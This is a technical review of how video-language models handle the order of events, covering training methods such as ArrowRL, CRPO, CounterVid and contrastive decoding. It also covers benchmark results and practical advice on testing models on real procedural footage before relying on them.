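Du and colleagues later applied ArrowRL to Qwen3-VL with their own training questions and found no benefit over rewarding correct answers alone. With ArrowRL, pair accuracy on DyBench was 47.5% for the 4B model and 52.2% for the 8B model, compared with 48.2% and 52.4% when only correct answers were rewarded. Scores on VideoMME and MVBench, two general benchmarks of ordinary videos, stayed the same or rose slightly.

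### Why an extra reward can cancel out

Du and colleagues argue that some extra rewards have no effect because of the way the training method scales them. The method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If every correct answer also earns a bonus of 0.3, the average and the standard deviation both become 0.65, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

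The same thing happens with any number of correct answers. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a shared bonus of C turns each reward from c into (1 + C) × c. This multiplies both the reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation by 1 + C, so the factor cancels when the first is divided by the second.

An earlier method, T-GRPO, uses a bonus of this kind, adding 0.3 to the reward for each correct answer in a group if the model does at least as well with the frames in order as with them shuffled. For both model sizes, its pair accuracy on DyBench was about 2 points higher than when only correct answers were rewarded. If the bonus cancelled completely, T-GRPO should do no better. The separate format reward could explain the difference, because the bonus doesn't scale that reward. The difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

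ArrowRL's extra reward often doesn't cancel. Suppose the options are "opening", "closing" and "staying still", the correct answer is "opening", and the model answers "closing" for the reversed clip. "Opening" earns 1.5, "staying still" earns 0.5 and "closing" earns 0, so training pushes hardest against the answer that fits the reversed clip. With only two options, the wrong answer is also the model's answer for the reversed clip, so the rewards are 1.5 and 0 and the extra reward cancels.

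For descriptions, the extra reward differs from one answer to the next, so the scaling doesn't cancel it either. The original ArrowRL training included many descriptions and open-ended questions, while the later comparison graded answers only as right or wrong. This may be one reason the original did better. Du and colleagues themselves say the cancellation doesn't affect every reward based on altered videos.

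### Training on both clips

In May 2026, Du and colleagues proposed counterfactual relational policy optimization (CRPO), which trains the model on its answers to both the original clip and a reversed or mirrored version. Before training, a text-only language model, DeepSeek-R1, is given each question with its options and correct answer, and labels whether reversing or mirroring the clip would change that answer. Its labels matched human labels in 188 of 200 checks.

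| Question | Reward on the original clip | Reward on the reversed clip |
|---|---|---|
| Is the door opening or closing? (opening) | 1 for "opening" | 1 for any answer except "opening" |
| What colour is the door? (blue) | 1 for "blue" | 1 for "blue" |

The colour question discourages the model from changing its answer just because a clip looks odd. An answer rewarded on one clip also gets a bonus of up to 0.3, depending on how many answers to the other clip were rewarded. All the rewarded answers in a group get the same bonus, so it could cancel like T-GRPO's. To prevent this, CRPO divides the advantages for both clips by one common standard deviation. Rewards also differ among the answers to the altered clip, and these differences don't cancel.

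The altered clips don't need labels, but a model can earn the reward for them with a wrong answer. For the reversed door, "staying still" earns as much as "closing". The correct answer may also be missing from the options, so training adds "None of the above". The 4B model's rate of choosing this option settled at about a quarter for the altered clips but only a few percent for the originals, which suggests that it didn't simply learn to pick it every time.

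The table gives pair accuracy on DyBench for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Training | Reversible Dynamics | Moving Direction | Event Sequence | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 50.4% |
| Correct answers only | 71.8% | 17.6% | 66.3% | 52.4% |
| T-GRPO | 74.3% | 20.0% | 67.6% | 54.5% |
| ArrowRL | 71.2% | 19.4% | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| CRPO | 81.5% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 58.1% |

CRPO raised the 4B model's overall pair accuracy from 45.4% to 54.8%. Because CRPO collects twice as many answers per question, Du and colleagues also tested a version that doubled the number of answers but rewarded only correct ones. It reached 50.2%, so the extra computation explains only part of the gain.

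CRPO never trains on reordered segments, so Event Sequence tests whether the gains carry over to another kind of alteration. The 8B model gained 10.8 points, but rewarding correct answers alone raised its score by 6.6, so CRPO itself added about 4 points. For the 4B model, it added about 7. Scores on Moving Direction barely improved, perhaps because only about 6% of the training questions had answers that depended on left and right.

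CRPO also narrowed the gap between original and altered videos, from 22 to 18 points for the 4B model and from 21 to 18 for the 8B model, but most of the gap remains. Accuracy on ordinary clips rose, by about 3 points on DyBench's original videos and about 1 point on VideoMME and MVBench.

### Learning from generated clips

Reversing or mirroring a clip produces only certain changes. *CounterVid*, from January 2026, instead uses generative models to make several short videos that start from the same picture. A language model proposes different possible next actions, an image editor draws how each would end, and a video generator fills in about three seconds of movement. *CounterVid* joins these clips in different orders to create questions about sequence.

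The training uses about 26,000 pairs of two kinds. In some, the video stays the same and the model learns to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. In the others, the answer stays the same and the model learns to give it a higher probability with the right video than with the wrong one. A model that ignored the video would give the answer the same probability both times, so the second kind of pair directly penalizes ignoring the video.

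| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: before | Answer pairs only | Both kinds | InternVL3-9B: before | Answer pairs only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put generated clips in order | 16.5% | 37.1% | 43.8% | 13.2% | 56.4% | 61.3% |
| VidHalluc, sequence questions | 82.7% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 39.3% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| EventHallusion | 70.1% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| TempCompass, match the caption | 76.2% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% |

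Most of the improvement came from the pairs of answers, and the pairs of videos added 5 to 7 points on ordering. The gains carried over to VidHalluc, an outside test, but the pairs of videos made almost no difference on EventHallusion, which includes rare events that really happened. The generated clips mostly show alternative actions with no strong usual order, so a model trained on them learns to notice order but doesn't often have to reject a familiar sequence.

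InternVL3-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each changed by less than half a point on VideoMME and on NExT-QA's multiple-choice questions. But at matching captions to TempCompass videos, InternVL3-9B lost 7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 4, so the side effects depend on the model.

*Taming Hallucinations* (December 2025) takes a related approach but edits real videos to show things that defy common sense, then trains a model on questions about both the original and edited versions. This is closer to expectation bias because the edited clip contradicts what a model has learned, instead of just showing a different ordinary action.

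### Adding altered clips from the start

Kim and colleagues trained V-JEPA-LM, released in November 2026, with altered clips included at the stage when the language model first learns to use video. About 6% of its training examples use one of 14 kinds of alteration. Some reverse an action, swap two events or change the speed of a movement. Others stop a clip before the action ends and include a question about whether the action was completed, similar to the sports clips where models reported landings that weren't shown.

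The researchers trained 2-billion-parameter versions with and without these examples, using two vision encoders: SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, and V-JEPA, which models change across frames. Another version replaced the 14 alterations with a single question about playback direction. The table shows results after 8,000 training steps.

| Encoder and altered clips | Speed | Direction of movement | Original and reversed clip both right | General knowledge |
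|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, none | 34.0% | 39.9% | 19.4% | 63.5% |
| SigLIP, all 14 kinds | 45.4% | 40.0% | 19.7% | 62.6% |
| V-JEPA, none | 32.4% | 59.7% | 32.3% | 64.1% |
| V-JEPA, playback direction only | 33.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% | 63.6% |
| V-JEPA, all 14 kinds | 65.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 63.7% |

The largest gain by far was on speed. The rate of getting both an ordinary clip and its reversal right rose by only 4.5 points with V-JEPA and hardly at all with SigLIP. General knowledge stayed about the same with either encoder. Extra examples may not be enough to fix the answers if an encoder passes on little usable information about direction.

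The version trained on playback direction judged 95.9% of unseen clips correctly, but it did no better on most other tests than the version trained without altered clips. So a model can learn to detect reversed footage without getting better at describing what happens in it. This is a reason to be cautious about a method whose gains are mainly on the kind of alteration used in training.

The gains on speed did carry over to clips that play twice in a row at different speeds, an arrangement the training never used for speed questions. On these clips, the finished models from Kim and colleagues scored between 92.5% and 99.2%, while other open models scored at most 52%. Matched examples also helped. When the training data kept differently altered versions of the same scene together, the model judged both versions correctly in 96.7% of pairs with unfamiliar speed ratios, compared with 84.4% when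 each scene was used only once.

### Writing down the events before answering

With MECoT, Ahn and colleagues train a model to describe videos one event at a time. A typical caption may compress entering a room, sitting down and typing into "working at a desk", which loses the sequence. The researchers used a video-language model to describe each segment and GPT-4o-mini to merge the descriptions, then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the resulting 120,000 detailed accounts. To answer a question, the trained model first writes down the events in order, then uses that text to help it answer.

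| Method | Four events in exact order | Eight events in exact order |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| Writing the events first | 23.7% | 0.7% |
| Event-by-event training | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Both | 41.7% | 4.3% |

These scores come from VECTOR. Writing the events first barely helped without the training, as expected if the original model's written account was no better than its direct answer. With both changes, the model still got fewer than half of the four-event sequences right, but its accuracy at finding the position of a single named event rose from 37% to 93% with four events and from 21% to 71% with eight. GPT-4o scored 76% and 46%, respectively.

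Scores rose on nine other benchmarks of ordinary clips, though mostly by less than 2 points and by only 0.1 points on TVBench. But the events in VECTOR's videos have no usual order, so these results don't show whether MECoT would help with a recipe video that starts with the serving. It could even make the answers worse, because if the model's written account puts the steps back in their usual order, the final answer will probably repeat the mistake. A fair test would compare the trained and untrained models on the shuffled instructional videos that Ahn and colleagues used to measure the bias.

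### Comparing the answer with one from a degraded video

*Contrastive decoding* changes how a system chooses its answer and requires no training. The system runs the model once with the real video and once with a degraded version, such as one with shuffled frames. It then favours answers more likely with the real video than the degraded one. In 2024, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues proposed such a method for video along with EventHallusion. Their degraded version is a copy of the video with its temporal information disrupted. *SEASON* (2025) adapts the comparison for each token of the answer, depending on whether the model seems more likely to make a temporal or a spatial mistake.

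A common version of the calculation gives each answer this score:

score = (probability with the real video)^(1 + strength) / (probability with the degraded video)^strength

The scores are then scaled to add up to 100%. In an invented example with a strength of 1, a recipe video starts with the serving, and the model must choose between the usual order and the order shown.

| | Usual order | Order shown |
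|---|---|---|
| Real video | 60% | 40% |
| Degraded video | 80% | 20% |
| After the comparison | 36% | 64% |

The usual order scores 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45, and the order shown scores 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.80. The model originally preferred the usual order, but that answer was less likely with the real video than with the degraded one, so the comparison changes the choice to the order shown.

The weighted form of Bayes' rule explains why this can work. If the degraded video leaves the model with only its event prior, a strength of 1 keeps the prior unchanged and doubles the weight of the evidence from the clip. This exactly corrects a model that gives the evidence half its proper weight, but overcorrects one that already weighs it properly.

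If the model assigns the usual order a probability of 80% with both videos, the score stays at 0.8² / 0.8 = 0.8. Contrastive decoding may therefore help with a prior override but not with an encoding failure. Shin and colleagues' method of strengthening the order signal inside the model has a similar limit.

The comparison can also turn a correct answer about an ordinary clip into a wrong one. Suppose the clip shows the usual order, but a blurry frame makes the model less sure of it, so the probability of the correct answer is 70% with the real video and 80% with the degraded one. The comparison lowers the probability from 70% to 58% at a strength of 1 and to 44% at a strength of 2, where the model gives the wrong answer.

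The effect also depends on how the video is degraded. Shuffled frames still show which events took place, so the comparison mainly affects their order. Black frames remove everything, so the comparison boosts all information from the clip, including objects and colours that have nothing to do with the sequence. *CounterVid* notes that methods of this kind can also require extra runs of the model, adding computation to each answer.

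### Do higher scores come from using the order of the frames?

A model can improve on a benchmark without getting better at following a sequence. To measure the difference, *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) tested models before and after training, giving them the frames in order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames. *Verifiable rewards* are rewards a program can calculate by checking an answer, like those in ArrowRL's multiple-choice questions.

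The next table covers four open models trained on questions about CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. The test has 105 questions about what would happen under different conditions, each with four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9% | 40.0 → 42.9% | 17.1 → 27.6% |
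| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2% | 20.0 → 22.9% | 4.8 → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8% | 67.6 → 66.7% | 16.2 → 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5% | 10.5 → 30.5% | 18.1 → 23.8% |

After training, only Qwen3-VL-4B did clearly better with the frames in order than with them shuffled, by about 12 points. Gemma-3-12B gained 23 points with the frames in order and 20 with them shuffled. It started far below chance, so much of its gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. All four models also improved when given no frames, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved more without the video than with it.

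Rewarding models directly for getting the order right didn't reliably help either. In another version of the training, models had to put shuffled parts of real videos back in order, judge playback direction and choose which frame came next. After this training, Qwen3-VL-4B was much better at answering the CLEVRER questions, but it scored almost the same with the frames shuffled (49.5%) as with them in order (50.5%).

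Sadhu and Cooper calculated the order-gain 41 times, across three tests, several versions of the training and the untrained models. The margin of error included zero in 38 of these. The margins were wide, often about 5 points in each direction, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored order. They also didn't check whether each question needed the order, and an object's position can reveal where a shuffled frame belongs.

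CRPO does better on the same check, because DyBench's questions do depend on how things change. Du and colleagues report that CRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's pair accuracy by 7.7 points with the frames in order and by 3.0 with them shuffled. The gain in pair accuracy from having the frames in order therefore grew from about 40 to 45 points. Accuracy on single questions without any video rose by 9 points, but only to about the level of guessing.

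Sadhu and Cooper also tested whether reinforcement learning works better than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. On a new set of CLEVRER questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.7% before training, 67.4% after reinforcement learning and 71.3% after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over three runs of each method. The order-gain was 2.8 points lower with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but the difference was again within the margin of error.

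Training on synthetic videos alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on real ones. After the CLEVRER training with verifiable rewards, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on questions about time from NExT-QA and from 62.1% to 36.9% on a selection from MVBench. The worst drop was on questions about the order in which characters appear, from 85.3% to 11.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B, however, improved on both sets. Adding questions about real videos to the 8B model's training reduced its losses to 1.0 points on NExT-QA and 2.3 on MVBench.

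## When can an answer about a video be relied on?

Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of a procedure, and in 20 of them someone did the steps out of order. A supervisor wants to find those 20. One model always reports the usual order. Another finds 14 of the 20 but also raises 49 false alarms.

| | Always reports the usual order | Follows the clip, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.5% |
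| Departures found | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49 |
| Recordings for a person to check | 0 | 63 |

The first model is more accurate but useless to the supervisor. A person who checks the 63 recordings flagged by the second model will find 14 departures, while 63 recordings picked at random would contain only one or two. But most of the second model's alarms are false and it misses six departures, so the supervisor can rely on it only to choose which recordings to watch.

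*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging a model's accuracy on the usual clips and its accuracy on the unusual clips. On this measure, the first model scores 50% and the second scores 82.5%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports a real case of the same problem. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to spot failed robot tasks, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the clips in that test showed failures. On 60 clips split evenly between failures and successes, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

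### Evidence from kitchens, laboratories and operating theatres

The best results come from systems trained for one set of tasks. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, trained models to follow first-person cooking videos and compare each step with written instructions. Their data cover five recipes and 4,741 labelled steps, 89% of them done correctly. The better of their two systems reached an F1 score of 84.1% for detecting mistakes, but only 56.4% for slips, where a step fails and someone has to put it right. The training videos included mistakes in the same five recipes, so the scores are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on a new procedure. The labels also don't include steps done in the wrong order.

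Written instructions help because they define what counts as a mistake. Pouring water into a bowl without oats looks normal, and is a mistake only if the recipe says to pour it into the bowl with oats. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) reports that general models can use the task instructions to find mistakes without extra training.

General models have done worse on laboratory videos. For *LabOS*, Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 200 sessions of researchers at work and asked four models to write out the steps or identify errors, such as a breach of sterile technique or a wrong step. Experts graded the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for writing out the steps, at 2.86, and the leading models scored only about 2 for identifying errors. A 235-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained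 on laboratory videos detected errors with over 90% accuracy on held-out data, although accuracy alone doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes the system warning a wearer who reaches for the wrong tube, which illustrates the intended use but doesn't show how often the warnings are right.

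*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions about published laboratory videos, some of them about the order of steps. The models had trouble tracking how materials change from step to step. But the videos demonstrate the correct protocol, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could catch a researcher departing from it.

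People also find it hard to answer questions about assembly recordings. In *ProMQA-Assembly* (2025), three people averaged 67.5% on small samples of the questions. Their mistakes often came from losing track of which steps were complete or missing a small detail. Human graders gave models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families 46%, 33% and 32% for their answers. These scores are not only for questions about the order of steps.

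*SurgQ-VLM* (2026) points out that documenting an operation and assessing a surgeon's skill both depend on what happened and in what order, but most surgical question-answering tests use single frames, which can't show order. In *STSG-VQA*, Li and Sarikaya (2026) generated questions about sequence, duration and timing from 45 recordings of gallbladder removal.

| | No video | 16 frames |
|---|---|---|
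| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| Hulu-Med-4B, a medical model | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Hulu-Med-4B after training | 51.6% | 65.1% |

Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B did almost as well without the video as with it. Its score on questions about order rose from 38.0% to 63.2% after training. The training also made the video much more useful to both models, but a third of the answers were still wrong. The test shows that the untrained models made little use of the footage. It doesn't show what they would say about an operation that departed from routine, because nobody selected these operations for unusual steps.

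### Evidence from roads and robots

In one probe by Sethuraman and colleagues, eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, watched real driving footage and had to say whether the car changed lanes. Their F1 scores ranged from 14% to 31%, mainly because they kept answering that the car stayed in its lane. People made no mistakes on 50 such clips. Nobody had edited the driving itself, so an unnatural cut can't explain the errors. But the same models scored at most 24% when naming simple camera movements, where guessing would give 17%, so they may have failed to detect the lane change and fallen back on the more common answer.

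The largest test on natural footage uses videos of robots. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures were unstaged. They asked 13 models whether each attempt succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models did well when the movement of a large object showed whether the robot had succeeded, but none scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are properly connected.

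In one recording, a robot drops an apple before reaching a bowl. Gemma-4-31B-it answered that the task had succeeded and wrote in its reasoning that the apple was in the bowl. This looks like expectation bias, since a robot that carries an apple towards a bowl usually puts it there. Navasardyan and colleagues report a general tendency to assume success when the evidence is ambiguous, but they base this on reading a small share of one model's errors and say it isn't a statistical finding. Two specialized detectors, by contrast, nearly always answered "failure".

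The risk of expectation bias in incident review is still mostly inferred from other settings. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that this bias matters wherever the whole task is to report what is happening, but their clips show cooking, everyday activities and driving, not incidents under investigation. It is reasonable to worry that a model would put the events of an accident in a more familiar order, but how often that happens is unknown.

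### Do altered clips predict errors on natural footage?

Real mistakes look different from most mistakes created by editing a video. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, note that careless edits create impossible situations, such as a full cup of coffee that nobody poured. People tend to swap steps when the procedure doesn't strictly require an order, and they often notice and go back. A real mistake may therefore include a pause, a repeated step or a correction, and it has no abrupt cut.

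These differences could make altered clips either harder or easier than real ones. A cut may confuse the model, but a finished dish that appears before its raw ingredients is a much stronger clue that the order is unusual than salt added too early. Passing or failing on edited clips therefore may not predict whether a model would notice a real mistake.

Loginova and Keller try to make altered clips more realistic. Their method picks a mistake that a person could plausibly make at a given step, adjusts the later steps to fit, and generates new footage for the parts that change. It produced 102 mistakes and 27 corrections from 50 recorded procedures.

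On FailBench, two models score somewhat higher when people staged the failures or created them after recording than when the failures were natural. By our averages, Gemini 3 Flash scores 74% on the eight sources with natural failures and about 80% on four sources with staged or created ones, while Gemma-4-31B-it scores 72% and 81%. The comparison is rough because the sources also differ in their robots, cameras and tasks, and Gemini's scores on natural failures alone range from 60% to 89%.

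Training on altered clips can help a model judge familiar footage without helping it judge other recordings. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector partly on successful robot runs that they had altered to fail. The detector helped a robot system complete more tasks, in simulation and in the real world. In FailBench, it scored 85% and 74% on the two sources released by its creators. On the other eleven it averaged 60%, while the general model it was built from averaged 64%.

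Footage of naturally unusual events is better for estimating how often a model will be wrong in use. Altered clips are better for finding out why, because each can be compared with its ordinary version. To test directly whether results on one kind of clip predict results on the other, a study would score the same models on edited and real departures from the same procedure. None of these studies does that for the order of steps.

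### How to check a model before using it

The most valuable test clips show real departures from the procedure in question. If 2% of recordings contain one, a random sample of 100 will have about two, so the user has to look for departures in incident logs, rejected batches or training sessions. Someone who knows the work should decide which departures matter, because *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) identifies the distinction between an acceptable variation and an error as a key problem. The test also needs ordinary recordings of the same procedure from the same cameras.

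Altered copies of ordinary recordings can fill gaps in the collection. The user can cut a recording into steps and rejoin them in a different order, and rejoin some copies in the original order to check whether the cuts alone affect the answers. Scores for these copies should stay separate from scores for recordings of real departures from what usually happens.

The question should be neutral, for example "Describe what happens, in the order the video shows it." It shouldn't list the steps, since leading wording can influence the answer more than the video does. A model checking a procedure eventually needs the instructions, but one option is to get the description first and compare it with the instructions in a separate request. The systems from Feldman and colleagues did well with the instructions present throughout, but they had been trained to find departures from them.

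The model should also be able to answer "cannot tell", and the test should include some clips where that is correct, because a model may not choose the option even when it is offered. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely chose it for short black videos, and chose it for only 1.0% of black videos lasting 45 seconds.

The frames must cover every step that matters. If the shortest step lasts four seconds, one frame every two seconds will normally catch it twice. Lee and colleagues found that sparse sampling also seems to make models rely more on what usually happens. More frames won't necessarily solve the problem. In the surgical test, going from 8 to 32 frames raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 4 points and changed the other three models' scores by less than 1 point. Some of those questions covered ten minutes or more, so even 32 frames left gaps of at least about 19 seconds.

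Questions about small details may need a closer view. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped robot videos to the region that decided the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong, so it is worth testing before use.

Finally, the user should report results for usual and unusual clips separately, along with how often the wrong answers described what usually happens. The uncertainty of a score also depends on the number of clips, as the next table shows for a score of 70%.

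| Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | about 46 to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | about 60 to 79% |
| 280 of 400 | about 65 to 74% |

With only 20 departures, the supervisor in the opening example can't tell whether the model finds most of them or fewer than half. Even a model that found all 20 could miss about one in six over the long run. These intervals assume that the clips are independent and typical of later use. Ten recordings of the same worker making the same mistake provide much less information than ten separate cases.

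A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual clips will make alarms look more trustworthy than they are. Suppose the model flags 70 of 100 unusual clips and raises 5 false alarms on 100 ordinary ones, so 93% of its alarms in the test are right. Among the company's 1,000 recordings, of which 20 are unusual and 980 ordinary, the same rates give 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 22% are right. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because 5 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 16 to 111 false alarms among the 980 ordinary recordings.

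### Which questions need a person?

Answers are less prone to expectation bias when a single clear frame is enough to answer the question. Rahman found that shuffling the frames barely affected answers about which action a clip shows. In *LabProc and Tacit*, Claude Opus was 41 points ahead of a small specialized video model at recognizing the state of a laboratory procedure from one frame. On questions that depended only on motion, it was 9 points behind (57.6% to 66.7%).

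| Question | Sensible use of the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a kettle on the bench? | Usually enough, with spot checks, if the kettle is clearly visible |
| What is the person doing? | Useful for searching footage, but the wording may suggest the answer |
| Which of two visible steps came first? | Useful for choosing clips to review, after a test on unusual orders |
| Did the person skip a step, or finish it? | A person should watch the relevant footage |
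| Did the two parts connect? | A person should check a close view, or use another sensor |
| When did it happen, and for how long? | A person should measure it in the original recording |

An answer that is less exposed to this bias can still be wrong, because a model can misread a small or partly hidden object. A person should also check the footage whenever the answer could lead to discipline, a safety decision or a medical conclusion, even if the question seems simple. The reviewer should watch the footage around the moment the model identifies, because models often give the wrong time for an event they have found.

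### Which current models have results?

The newest models with published results have mostly faced the easier tests.

| Model | Relevant tests | What the results leave open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Order of two clearly visible actions | Sequences that contradict a usual order |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Reversed actions and swapped segments | Impossible events and missing steps |
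| Gemini 3 Pro | Events in slapstick footage | A comparison with ordinary clips |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Success or failure of robot tasks | Order of steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano | Reordered recipes, missing events and altered videos | Whether their successors do better |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Missing events and altered videos | Reordered recipes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled instructional videos | Whether newer Claude models do better |

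None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. An older model's results, good or bad, don't establish how a newer model in the same family will behave, so a user who switches models should run the check again on the same clips.
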